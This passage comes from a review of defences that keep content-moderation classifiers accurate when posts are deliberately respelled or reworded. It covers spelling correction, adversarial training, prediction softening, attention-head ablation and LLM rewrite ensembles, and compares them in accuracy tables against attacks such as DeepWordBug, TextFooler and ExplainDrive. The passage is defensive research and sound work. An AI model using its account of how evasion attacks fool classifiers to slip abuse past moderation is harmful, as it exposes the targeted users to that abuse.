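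A corrector that ignores the surrounding words and treats all single edits as equally likely would change "wat" in the invented tweet about the series finale to "was" instead of "what", because both are one edit away and "was" is more common. It might also turn "ngl" into "nil". The errors can be worse with algospeak. "Seggs" is one letter from "eggs", and "unalive" is two letters from "alive", which means the opposite. In dialect writing, a corrector may remove the features that show how the writer speaks, just as converting "democRATs" to lower case removes the insult.

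Ye and colleagues suggest that Pyspellchecker, which uses the formula above, restored more words than some more advanced tools because it always gave its best guess, however unlikely, while the others left doubtful words unchanged. Guessing helps in a test where every comment contains a disguised word, but in ordinary posts it would alter names and slang that needed no correction.

Several of the studies measured what their defence did to accuracy on unaltered text:

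| Defence | Unaltered text | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on DeepWordBug | Film review sentences | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Training on DeepWordBug | Offensive and other tweets | 81.0% | 77.1% |
| Training on TextFooler | Film review sentences | 83.7% | 80.5% |
| Training on TextFooler | Offensive and other tweets | 81.0% | 78.5% |
| Word recogniser, unknown words become "a" | Film review sentences | 90.3% | 88.3% |
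| Word recogniser, unknown words become "a" | Sentence pairs, same meaning or not | 89.0% | 84.0% |
| Adversarial Text Normalizer | Hateful and harmless statements | 74.1 (score) | 74.2 (score) |

Dyrmishi and colleagues call the losses in their experiment negligible, but a fall of 3.9 points on 1,324 tweets means about 52 more mistakes. Training on DeepWordBug barely reduced accuracy on film reviews, so a developer who checked only reviews would have missed the drop on tweets. The word recogniser lost five points because it changed correctly spelled names. That test used only 200 examples, but social media posts are full of usernames, nicknames and the names of minor celebrities, so the loss on posts could easily be greater.

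The normaliser's protection also may not be as free of drawbacks as it appears, because its test statements were not a sample of everyday posts. For example, a rule that converts Cyrillic look-alikes to Latin letters would garble a real Russian word. Overall scores do not reveal false positives, the harmless posts that a filter wrongly flags. The studies of the word recogniser, the normaliser and the NoisyHate correctors did not measure how often correction makes a harmless informal post look abusive.

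### Softer predictions and repeated rewriting

More recent defences rely less on spelling. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) compared seven existing defences and one of their own on film reviews, paraphrases, science questions and everyday reasoning. Their benchmark has no social media posts or human-written perturbations, and its only attacks are TextFooler and TextBugger.

The best defences soften the model's predictions during training by dividing its raw scores by about ten before converting them to probabilities. On SST-2, this raised BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 6.6% to 43.3%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered sentences. A text version of PGD, which adds small changes to the model's numerical representation of words, reached only 8.7% and took several times as long to train.

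Both attacks rely on confidence scores, so a defence can succeed either by making the correct answer harder to overturn or by making the scores less useful to the attacker. Only the first would help against someone who respells an insult and sees just whether the post stays up. The benchmark does not measure how much of the improvement comes from making the correct answer harder to overturn.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, found that switching off a single attention head inside a toxicity classifier could restore up to 70 points of accuracy under attack. Attention heads are components that help determine which words a model relates to each other. Switching one off lowered accuracy on unaltered text by at most 0.6 points. They also found that attacks worked better on comments about some minority groups than others, so a classifier with good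 average accuracy can still give poor protection to the people most often abused.

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses real posts: 998 comments for detecting hate speech, 6,425 tweets about news events for detecting rumours, and 10,319 posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Its defence uses a language model to rewrite each post several times without changing its meaning. A classifier scores the original and every rewrite, and the average score determines the classification. An evader may find one wording that fools the classifier, but the rewrites probably won't fool it too.

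The table shows how often four attacks succeeded on the rumour tweets. TFAdjusted replaces words with synonyms, TREPAT rephrases text with a language model, and ExplainDrive alters the most influential parts of a text in several ways.

| Defence | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 57% | 58% | 44% | 75% |
| Adversarial training | 51% | 49% | 40% | 63% |
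| Language model cleans the text | 19% | 21% | 20% | 35% |
| Several rewrites, one classifier | 16% | 16% | 23% | 32% |
| Several rewrites, five classifiers | 12% | 15% | 15% | 20% |

Most of the benefit comes simply from having a language model restate the post. The complete system, which also learns how much weight to give each prediction, lowered ExplainDrive's success rate to 13% without training on that attack. The best rival defence, which the researchers had strengthened with similar components, lowered it to 15%.

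Chai and colleagues support the method with a proof. If each version's score has an average of μ and a variance of σ², and the threshold for calling a post harmful is ε, then with N rewrites

P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / ((N + 1)(μ − ε)²)

More rewrites should therefore make the decision more reliable, but only if μ is on the correct side of the threshold and the errors in different versions are unrelated. If the errors in any two versions have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/(N + 1)), which never falls below ρσ² however many rewrites there are. If a language model doesn't recognise "corn" as a code word, all its rewrites will be about maize, and averaging them will not reveal what the writer meant.

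The posts in this study are real, but programs made all the alterations, so the study doesn't show how the defence would handle alterations written by people. Accuracy after an attack is also a poor guide to false positives on ordinary posts, because it is measured only on altered texts and texts that the classifier had already got wrong. Rewriting could cause false positives if the language model misread a joke or a reclaimed slur, and it could hide abuse by restating an insult too politely. Some models refuse to restate hateful text, so the researchers used Llama, which they could run themselves.
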